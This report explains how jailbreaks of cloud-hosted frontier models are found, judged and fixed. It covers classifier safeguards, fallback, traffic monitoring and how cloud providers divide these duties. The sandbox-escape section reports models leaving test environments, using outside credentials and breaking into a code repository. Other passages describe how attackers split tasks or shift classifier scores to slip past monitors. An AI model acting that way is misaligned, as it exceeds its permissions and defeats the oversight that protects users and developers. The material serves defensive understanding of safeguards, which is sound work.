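# Jailbreaks of cloud-hosted frontier models found by cloud providers and partners: how they are found, judged, disclosed and fixed

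## Who has access to a cloud-hosted model, and what is a jailbreak?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop these models and sell access to copies running in data centres, often through another company's cloud service. The strongest models can help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology, so developers add safeguards meant to refuse or block requests for such help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

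Developers look for jailbreaks in their own models, but customers, security firms, government institutes, independent researchers and the cloud companies that host the models also find them. In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users for almost three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

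### Hosted models and published weights

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that turn an input into an output. When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. A person types a request into an app, or a customer's software sends one through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). The servers run the request through the model and send back the answer without giving the user the weights.

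The developer can therefore change the safeguards for every user at once after release. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off all access to Fable 5, then trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It put the classifier in place before restoring access on 1 July. Customers did not have to install anything and could not keep the old version.

Once a model's weights are published, anyone can download them, run the model on private hardware and train the refusals out of it, and the developer cannot reach the copies. A safer version released later protects only against people who choose to use it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports complaints from security researchers that limits on OpenAI's hosted models put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails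 removed.

Attackers can still reach the safeguards of a hosted model. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, points out that a jailbreak by prompt requires no access to weights, training data or system internals. Anyone with an account can try one through the public prompt interface.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much harmful behaviour they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that the developer blocked only out of caution, which gains the user little. Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones slip through. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one specific behaviour, which may be harmful. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour with one technique.

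A jailbreak is minor if it only gets a guarded model to point out a programming mistake that weaker models point out freely. It is a narrow harmful jailbreak if it produces working attack code for one kind of flaw but fails on everything else. It is universal, or close to it, if it keeps working from one stage of an attack to the next and then on other targets.

The line is hard to draw in cybersecurity because much of the work is dual use, meaning useful to both defenders and attackers. A company looking for flaws to repair in its own code and an intruder looking for a way into the same code can make requests that look identical. In its later post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic writes that for riskier tasks, such as breaking into a system, the difference between legitimate and harmful work depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. The text of a request often doesn't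 contain enough information for a model to distinguish the two. Anthropic also excludes some tricks entirely in the same post. It does not try to stop users from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts), and it publishes those prompts itself.

"Universal" has no single agreed test either. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with most of the frontier developers, reserves the word for techniques that carry a user through harmful processes requiring many exchanges with the model, as opposed to a single toxic remark. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, use it for jailbreaks that work consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries. Two research papers put numbers on the idea:

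- In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse.
- In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants try to get detailed answers to eight target questions with one strategy. An answer counts as a success if it earns at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards.

These differences affect what a reader can conclude from a headline result. *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite one that got the model to assist with cyberattacks. Both can be true, because the first result covers only the techniques one team tried, scored by that team's threshold, and others may find a jailbreak that the team missed.

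### Theft, prompt injection and sandbox escape

News coverage often runs jailbreaks together with other failures that have different causes and call for different repairs.

Stealing a model's weights is different from jailbreaking it. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model and can run it without the classifiers and monitoring that surround the hosted version. A jailbreaker gets only answers, one at a time, for as long as the technique works and the account stays open. Distillation falls between the two. A competitor collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them, which requires accounts but no break-in. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) cites Anthropic's claim that illicit distillation of Claude now happens at industrial scale and can reproduce its capabilities without its safeguards.

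Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in who the attacker is. The user carries out a jailbreak to get forbidden output, whereas a prompt injection is an outsider's attack on the user. The outsider hides instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a file. For example, an assistant that summarises a customer's inbox might read an email with instructions to forward the contents to a stranger. The developer has to get the model to treat such text as information rather than as orders, and blocking dangerous topics would do little to help.

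A model can also leave its test environment without being asked to. Developers test models in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, and a model may find a way out while pursuing its task. According to The Vanguard USA, which draws on CyberScoop, OpenAI models did this in the summer of 2026 and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code, without any user having tricked them past a safeguard.

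Anthropic measures this tendency separately from resistance to jailbreaks. According to Help Net Security, the company ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them impossible to solve from inside. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. These figures measure what the models do when something blocks them from reaching a goal, not how easily a person could talk either model into a forbidden task.

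### One model, two releases

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 of both, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

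Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the safeguards that hand a request to a weaker model, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively like Mythos 5. A jailbreak that defeated all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would therefore give any customer roughly the cyber capabilities Anthropic reserves for vetted defenders. A minor jailbreak would give far less, which is why so much of the argument over the Amazon finding was about which kind of jailbreak it was.

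### Who can reach the model

Seven kinds of outsiders can send requests to a hosted model, and they differ in what they can see, what they are allowed to do and which version they can use.

| Third party | Way in | What it can typically see or do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | App, API or cloud service | Sends requests; sees the answers and, on some models, a notice that a safeguard has stepped in |
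| Cloud host | Its own cloud service, plus accounts for its own staff | Sells access and runs the service around the model; can test the model as any customer can |
| Vetted partner | Invitation or application | Uses a model with fewer safeguards, for defensive or research work |
| Contracted red-teamer | Contract or bounty programme | Attacks the safeguarded model with permission and reports what gets through |
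| Government tester | Agreement with the developer | Tests the model and its safeguards, often before release |
| Rival developer | Usually an ordinary customer account | Compares the model with its own; may share findings through industry bodies |
| User of stolen credentials | Someone else's password or API key | Whatever the rightful owner can see or do |

Ordinary customers are by far the largest group. Fable 5 notifies users when it blocks a request and passes it to a weaker model, so a customer probing the safeguards learns at once whether an attempt has failed. Anthropic announced at launch that it would keep all traffic on models of Fable 5's class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds, partly to spot new jailbreaks. Independent researchers without a contract also count as ordinary customers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that probing for harmful outputs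 breaches developers' usage policies, whatever the motive.

A cloud host has commercial control that customers lack. In April 2026 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered an earlier Mythos model through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Only organisations on an initial allow-list could use it, and AWS account teams contacted them directly. How much of the traffic or the safeguards a host can inspect depends on how it and the developer divide the work, but its researchers may need only an account to find a jailbreak.

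The number of vetted partners has grown. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early use of its strongest cyber-capable models. It named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple and CrowdStrike, and extended access to over 40 other organisations. It later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI takes applications for its own programme, Daybreak, through which it offered a specialised model in November 2026 (OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this strategy "selective access" and argues that it lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

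A partner with Mythos 5 doesn't need a jailbreak for most cyber work. It may still run into other safeguards, because Anthropic lifted only the cyber restrictions for Glasswing partners and planned separate access for biology researchers. The partner is also better able to judge how useful a jailbreak of Fable 5 is, because it can give both models the same task and check how much of the unrestricted answer the jailbroken model provides. The scoring in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is based on the same comparison.

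Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, red-teamers received API access to the defended model and submitted their attempts and how long each took to develop. Bounties rose with the number of target questions they got the model to answer, up to $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. A red-teaming contract changes the finder's legal position and pay, but it doesn't necessarily give them a closer view of the safeguards than a customer has.

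Government testers can get more access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair. Anthropic has since promised designated US government partners earlier access to models and safeguards, with its own technical staff working alongside them. The developer also learns from the testers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits red-teaming partnerships with UK AISI and CAISI for the substantive jailbreaks it studies.

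Rival developers mostly get access to each other's models the way ordinary customers do. When Anthropic assessed the Amazon report, it checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it.

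Stolen credentials are most dangerous when they belong to a vetted partner, because the thief can then use a less restricted model without needing a jailbreak. OpenAI added identity and account security requirements when it released GPT-6 Cyber. These requirements protect against this kind of access, which better refusals would not prevent.

### When the finder has other ties to the developer

One company can appear in several rows of the table. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, was a launch partner of Project Glasswing and builds its own AI models. The same is true of Google. When a company in this position discovers a jailbreak, it has a finding to report, as a security researcher with no stake in the developer would, but the jailbreak also affects its business interests.

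These roles create conflicting interests. A host loses sales when a model goes offline, and an investor loses money if the developer's reputation suffers, so both have reasons to keep a finding quiet or call it minor. A competitor has reason to call it serious. A customer that has built products on the model wants a quick fix that doesn't block its own harmless requests, and a partner whose access depends on the developer's goodwill may hesitate to publish. An outsider cannot tell from these interests alone which way a given report leans, and Amazon's roles are not evidence that its researchers were motivated by anything other than concern for security.

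The developer isn't a neutral judge either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Anthropic considers the Amazon technique minor, but it had a product to restore. It is now drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. All three of those cloud companies sell access to Fable, so the company that finds the next jailbreak may also host the model and have helped write the standard for judging how severe that jailbreak is.

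## How do the safeguards on a hosted model work?

Suppose an engineer gives Claude Fable 5 the code behind a company's login page and asks it to look for security flaws. When Fable 5 finds one, the engineer asks for a repair, and then for a program that exploits the flaw to prove it is real. Anthropic wants the model to write the repair and wants to block the exploit. It is willing to allow the search if weaker models could have found the same flaw.

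Anthropic combines several safeguards to sort such requests: account checks, classifiers that screen traffic, refusals trained into the model, and later analysis of stored conversations. It acknowledges that each is imperfect alone and relies on the combination to make misuse difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes this layering as general practice among developers. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

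### From the account to the answer

A customer's account determines which model they can use and which classifiers screen their traffic. The cyber classifiers do not screen Glasswing partners' traffic. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to a Cyber Verification Program. At launch, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 for work that could serve attack or defence.

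Vetting can fail because applicants can forge credentials, approved people change employers, and some attackers already work inside legitimate organisations. The Frontier Model Forum adds that manual vetting is hard to scale and that small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements, so they can lose access to tools they would have used well.

Once the account has passed, classifiers screen the conversation. In the simplest design, one classifier checks the request before it reaches the model and another checks the answer before it reaches the user. Fable 5's cyber safeguards instead work in two stages. The first is a probe, a very small classifier that screens all traffic. It is trained on internal activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text, which carry information about the text's content. If the probe flags a conversation, the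 conversation goes to the second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier. The results from both stages together determine whether to block.

This arrangement saves money because the probe reuses numbers that the main model computes anyway, and the expensive classifier runs only on the small share of traffic that looks suspicious. However, the Frontier Model Forum says that developers usually have to retrain probes for each new model version, and that probes may perform poorly on unfamiliar or complex examples.

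A block can come late in a long job. Anthropic ran Fable 5's safeguards on ExploitBench, a test that asks a model to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers, so the result shows how well they cover the subject but gives little evidence of how well they resist a jailbreak.

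The classifiers may also react to material that the user did not write. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the same two stages on Claude Opus 5, a later model. The checks on that model cover everything it reads, including files, search results and connected tools, and any of it can trigger a block. A harmless question about a folder containing a malware sample could therefore be blocked.

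If the classifiers let a request through, the model may still refuse it. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers and good refusals. People or other AI systems then rate its answers, and developers adjust the model towards higher-rated answers. The Frontier Model Forum lists OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's Constitutional AI as methods that use AI ratings, and both rely on written principles. It also describes training a model to give a safe partial answer to an ambiguous question, for example by explaining a type of attack without supplying the steps. Such training changes what the model tends to do but leaves its underlying abilities in place, so further training or a jailbreak can bring them out again.

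Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, includes a test of these refusals with the production classifiers off. Testers sent the model clearly harmful requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas. Through the API, without a system prompt, it responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its own app, the rate rose to 99.53%. The grading was strict enough that some answers failed for including procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use. On harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the model refused none through the API and 0.34% in the app. Trained refusals therefore block very few harmless requests, but on their own they miss too many harmful ones for a model with Mythos-level abilities.

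Developers decide how much protection to add by testing what a model can do. OpenAI's framework, as the Forum summarised it in January 2026, has a "High" level for models that automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or that automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. A "Critical" model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber tiers, which covers models that still need people to complete large operations, but added the blocking classifiers anyway because the model scored so well. Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, has no classifiers that block cyber requests.

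### Fallback and later analysis

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the response depends on how the user reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice naming it. By default, software that calls Fable 5 through the API gets only a refusal with a category code. The customer can write its own retry or ask Anthropic to pass blocked requests to a weaker model automatically. The fallback covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building frontier AI models.

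Opus 4.8 is a capable model, but it is much weaker than Mythos 5 at attacking software. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards a full break-in, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 and Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 in its better mode. The classifiers fired consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8. This conclusion doesn't hold if a jailbreak stops the classifiers from firing.

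Anthropic reported at launch that under 5% of sessions had a fallback. This is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive, because it includes correct blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) points out. The figure also covers all blocked subjects, not only cybersecurity, and counts a session with one fallback the same as a session with twenty. It predates the classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report, and that classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

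An average over all customers also hides large differences between kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so the test would have measured Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

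The last layer works after the conversation has ended. A classifier that judges one conversation can miss an attacker who divides a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces or spreads it over several accounts. Testers who attacked Fable 5.1 got useful pieces by dividing a task, though they needed a second model to finish the attack. Analysts who review many requests together are more likely to recognise the pattern, such as an account that asks a long series of increasingly specific questions about breaking into one kind of system.

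Anthropic can do this analysis because it stores traffic for 30 days. It promises to log every instance of human access, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. It also uses the stored traffic to find false positives. Doing this kind of analysis by hand is slow, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that it is hard to define suspicious patterns without invading users' privacy or flagging legitimate researchers, who also ask long series of specific questions.

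### Fable 5's four categories of cyber use

A classifier can enforce a policy only after someone has written it down. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; writing or debugging malware; hiding from security software; sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
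| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; escaping from a virtual machine; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
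| Benign | Secure coding; debugging; repairing known flaws; responding to an incident; taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The engineer's request to repair the login page is benign. The request for a break-in program is high-risk dual use because the program is an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The request to search for the flaw is low-risk if other models could find it and high-risk otherwise.

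Debugging malware is prohibited but reverse-engineering it is considered benign, even though both can start with a user pasting the same malicious code into the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as hiding from security software, but blocks them because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. These classifiers do not cover cheating in games, automated bypassing of CAPTCHAs, or fraud that involves no hacking. Separate classifiers cover some of these, and Anthropic does not consider the rest harmful.

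The rules on finding vulnerabilities changed within three months. Fable 5.1 lets every customer search for them in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software, because Anthropic reasons that attackers more often have to work without the source code. Having the source code is rough evidence that a user is authorised, since a company's own engineers have it and an intruder often doesn't. This doesn't work for open-source software, whose code anyone can download.

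### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cyber classifiers on a method it calls constitutional classifiers. Developers start with a constitution, a set of plain-language rules for which content to allow and which to block. They prompt a language model to generate many example requests and answers, including some that the rules allow and some that they block, then rewrite many of these in other languages and styles, including the style of known jailbreaks. They train the classifier on these labelled examples. If the policy changes, developers can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect them from real attackers.

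A classifier needs harmless training examples as much as harmful ones. If it were trained only on ransomware requests and cooking questions, it could do well on that data by blocking anything that mentions encryption. It needs many examples of both encrypting a customer database for safety and encrypting a victim's files for ransom to learn the difference.

Anthropic published the first paper on the method, *Constitutional Classifiers*, in January 2025. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version, and none found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the target questions. However, the early version refused far too many harmless requests. A revised version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic tested this version with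 automated attacks rather than another long human campaign.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from 2026, addressed both the compute demands and a weakness of the original design. The first system judged answers in isolation, so an answer that looked innocent without its question could get through. The newer classifiers read the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The paper also introduced the two-stage screening that Fable 5 uses, in which a probe that needs little compute runs before a classifier that needs much more. The full system used about one-fortieth as much compute as a single classifier reading every whole exchange. That single classifier was the team's own compute-heavy baseline, not the 2025 system. The full system refused 0.05% of production traffic during deployment. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new work.

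Both papers deal mainly with weapons such as chemical and biological ones, where few ordinary customers have reason to ask about anything close to the forbidden material. For Fable 5, Anthropic had to adapt the method to cybersecurity. It collected harmful cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and repeatedly added attacks generated by its own automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because it expects widespread abuse to take that form. Fable 5's fallback rate is much higher because its safeguards cover more and Anthropic chose to err on the side of blocking, although the rates are not directly comparable because one is a share of sessions and the other a share of traffic.

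### The safety margin

A trained classifier typically gives each exchange a score that estimates how likely it is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a cautious threshold blocks.

Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests would be harmful. If 10,000 of the requests were harmful instead, the same classifier would block 9,900 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones, so half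 of its blocks would be correct.

The next table shows what happens in the original example when the developer moves the threshold. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful stopped, of 100 | Harmless blocked, of 999,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 99 | About 10,000 |
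| Strict | 99.9% | 5% | 99.9 on average | About 50,000 |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. The strict threshold blocks another 40,000 harmless requests and stops, on average, fewer than one more harmful request. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the missed request could do. The lenient threshold is better if the worst outcome is a rude joke, but a developer might accept the strict one if one request in the million could help someone shut down a hospital's computers.

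The catch rate for single requests also overstates the protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, at least one in 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that catches a trick once will probably catch it again. But the attacker can learn from each failure, which is another reason to analyse accounts over time and close those that keep probing.

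Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. It expected the false positives to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. The wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A trick that makes requests look slightly safer than they are will first unblock those near the threshold, which are mostly harmless when the margin is wide. According to Anthropic, the requests unblocked by the technique in the Amazon report fall within this margin.

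Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately. The developer can also change the policy to allow some requests it used to block. Anthropic did this in Fable 5.1 when it opened source-code searches to everyone. This helps explain how the company could keep a wide safety margin on a more capable model and still report fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

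### Why cybersecurity is hard to guard

For years Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. A narrow block works when hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask, but many people use dangerous cybersecurity techniques in their jobs. A penetration tester, for example, has a contract with a company to break into its systems and report how. The model can't verify that permission, because an attacker can also paste in a contract or claim to have one.

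The Frontier Model Forum says malicious intent is very difficult to detect in cybersecurity. It suggests that classifiers instead consider who is asking, what kind of system is the target, and whether the help would remove a serious obstacle to an attack. Each is only partial evidence of intent. A request that names a hospital may come from an attacker or from the hospital's own IT department. A request that names no target may be a student's exercise, or part of an attack whose author left the target out.

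Anthropic's rule about "high-uplift" flaws, those that other widely available models cannot find, is also hard to apply. When the engineer asks Fable 5 to check the login page, the request is the same whether the code contains an obvious mistake or one that only a top expert would notice, and nobody yet knows which it is. The right category also depends on what competing models can do at the time, so a search that deserved a block in June may be routine by December. A classifier trained on fixed examples will fall behind unless the developer keeps updating it.

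Some of the same problems are starting to arise in biology. Anthropic no longer trusts its narrow list of forbidden biology questions, partly because models can now do real scientific work. Mythos 5 did well at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. As a temporary measure, Anthropic passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Doing the same for cybersecurity would have made Fable 5 far less useful for programming, because finding and fixing mistakes in code is ordinary software work.

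### What over-blocking costs defenders

Security researchers have complained that attackers who use open-weight models face none of the limits OpenAI sets. The same complaint applies to Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic meant to block penetration testing, red-teaming and bug bounty work, though it acknowledged that professionals do these things every day. Most of the blocks were correct under Anthropic's rules, so better classifiers would not have solved the problem for these professionals. They needed a different policy or a different kind of account.

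For other users, the safeguards trigger by mistake. A programmer who asks for a routine repair and is switched to Opus 4.8 gets a weaker model's answer with no security benefit. If the request came through the API without a fallback, the job may stop.

Anthropic has never denied that Fable 5 blocks too much. It argues that the model would otherwise have reached the public later, that an answer from Opus 4.8 is better than a refusal, and that it will narrow the safeguards as they improve. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the safeguards overeager but defends the decision. He argues that customers who object to a fallback on 5% of requests are comparing Fable 5 with an unrestricted Mythos 5 that was never offered to them, and that without the safeguards they would have had Opus for everything.

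That argument is convincing for a customer whose sessions rarely involve security. It is weaker for a security team, which might see a fallback on much of its work and get little from the new model. The team is no worse off than before Fable 5 came out, but it may be worse off relative to an attacker who has found a jailbreak or uses a model without safeguards. Vetted access solves part of this problem for those who can get it.

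Anthropic has since produced some evidence of improvement. To test Fable 5.1, it sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, though still more than those of Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic ran this test itself, and its usefulness depends on how well the language model recognised defensive work. Sonnet 5's more lenient safeguards also missed some of the searches of compiled software that Anthropic wanted to block.

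## Who runs the safeguards when another company's cloud serves the model?

A company that uses Claude Fable 5 through another firm's cloud may send its prompts to servers that Anthropic does not operate. Someone still has to run the classifiers, store the traffic, search it for misuse and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each split these jobs with the model's developer in a different way, and Microsoft has one arrangement for Claude and another for OpenAI's models.

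### Amazon Bedrock

AWS runs the servers behind Bedrock. In each region, it keeps each developer's models in a separate deployment account, a closed-off area of its cloud that developers cannot access.

Before Fable 5, this arrangement kept customers' conversations away from the developer. In an earlier edition of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS promised that its checks were fully automated and that it stored no prompts or answers. AWS reserved the right to share classifier metrics with developers, so a developer might have learned that abuse of its model was rising without seeing any prompts.

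Fable 5 was an exception to this practice in June 2026. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers had to choose a setting that sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them. In its launch post, AWS warned customers that their data would leave AWS's security boundary.

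AWS has since stopped sharing data with Anthropic, though the old setting still exists. The current rules in AWS's *Data retention* for its European Sovereign Cloud require Fable customers to let AWS keep their traffic for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review it. Other regions may differ. A customer who refuses review gets an error message from Fable 5 but can still use Opus 4.8 with nothing stored.

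The current edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that automated tools analyse the stored Fable traffic and that AWS staff may read anything a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the account holder to ask for an explanation, and it can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock.

It is less clear who runs Fable 5's real-time classifiers on Bedrock. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the models under its stricter data rules, states that the company's classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, even from customers whose data nobody stores. At launch, AWS charged the lower Opus price when a blocked request went to Opus 4.8, so the classifiers were working on Bedrock by then. Anthropic cannot enter the deployment accounts, so AWS presumably runs classifiers that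 Anthropic built. Neither company confirms this or explains how Anthropic's enforcement systems act on traffic that Anthropic never receives.

Customers who prefer to deal with Anthropic can use Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS offers alongside Bedrock (AWS, 2026). Anthropic handles the stored data there under the same controls as on its own API, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

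### Google Cloud

Google Cloud also sells Claude in two versions, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google sets the usage limits, bills customers and governs how their data is handled in the Google-managed version.

How closely Google monitors a customer depends on the model, under rules in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. For ordinary models, Google uses automated classifiers to detect abuse and may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of the standard online terms are exempt from this storage by default.

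Google applies stricter rules to other developers' models that it designates "Advanced AI". These include every version of Fable and Mythos and several OpenAI families, such as Astra and Sol. Google keeps logs of all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and customers must accept an addendum for each project before using these models. The same rules apply to recent Opus and Sonnet models only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

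Both Google and the developers run automated tools over these logs. Google employees may read flagged prompts, ask the customer about them and suspend the account if the abuse is severe or continues. In an earlier version of its rules, Google Cloud named only Google as running such tools. The developers may have started since then, or Google may not have mentioned them before.

Google and Anthropic describe the data flow differently. Google Cloud requires Fable 5 customers to allow their prompts and answers to be shared with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic tells the same customers that the stored data stays in Google's cloud. These statements could both be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs without copying them out, but neither company says whether they do, so a customer with strict privacy duties would need to ask.

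### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft rents out AI models through Foundry, a service that runs on its Azure cloud. Microsoft itself sells some of these models, including OpenAI's. It hosts them in its own environment, does not connect them to any service OpenAI operates, and does not let OpenAI see customers' prompts or answers.

Microsoft therefore monitors the use of these models. Its software checks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests abuse and may select a sample of the customer's traffic for review. Other AI models review the sample first, and authorised Microsoft employees look at it if necessary. An employee needs a manager's approval and can retrieve only conversations that are flagged or part of a suspicious pattern.

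For Claude, the arrangement is almost the reverse. Microsoft provides the computers, but Anthropic operates the model and is the data processor, the company that handles customers' data on their behalf. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can also choose to have Anthropic host the model on its own infrastructure when they configure the deployment. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Anthropic remains the seller and operator under both options, so where the model is hosted is a poor guide to who monitors the traffic.

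According to a description of the service from before the Azure-hosted option became generally available, Microsoft managed the interface that received requests and shared customers' contact details and usage volumes with Anthropic. It referred questions about screening for harmful content to Anthropic. Microsoft has not evaluated Anthropic's models under its own responsible AI standards and advises customers to run their own safety tests. Foundry's testing tools check for vulnerability to jailbreaks, so an ordinary customer who follows this advice could find a jailbreak.

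### The duties compared

The table covers Fable 5 on each of the three clouds, with OpenAI's models on Azure for contrast.

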